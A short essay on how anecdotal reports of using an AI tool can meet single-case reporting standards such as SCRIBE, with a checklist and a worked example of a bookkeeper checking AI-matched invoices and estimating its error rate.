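Researchers who study single cases already have standards for describing them. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* sets out the minimum that experts agreed readers need in order to judge a study or repeat it. It doesn't tell researchers how to design one. For medical trials of one patient, *N-of-1 trials* adds that a report should explain any changes from the original plan. A blog post about an AI tool can meet a similar standard in a paragraph if it includes:

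- the exact model, any important settings, and the date;
- the task, and how familiar the user was with that kind of work;
- how the user checked the result, and what the check could have missed;
- what they compared the tool with, and whether they timed both;
- how many attempts they made, including failures and abandoned ones;
- any interest in the answer, such as a job at the company, a course to sell or a published opinion to defend.

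Suppose a bookkeeper who pays for her own Claude Fable 5.2 subscription used it in November 2026 to match 400 invoices to payments. She checked 40 at random against bank statements and found two errors. The job took her two hours, including the checks, compared with six hours by hand in October. She stopped using the tool for invoices in foreign currencies after it got five of nine wrong.

A fair critic should accept that the tool can do this job, and that about 5% of the matches were probably wrong, with a plausible range from under 1% to 17%. The critic should also accept that she probably saved time, unless October was an unusually hard month or the undiscovered errors will take hours to fix. Her report does not show that the tool would suit a firm with mostly foreign suppliers, and the critic can use her figures to point this out. If the critic still thinks she is wrong about her own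 invoices, they should name an error her check would have missed or a reason the two months are not comparable, rather than just call her report an anecdote.
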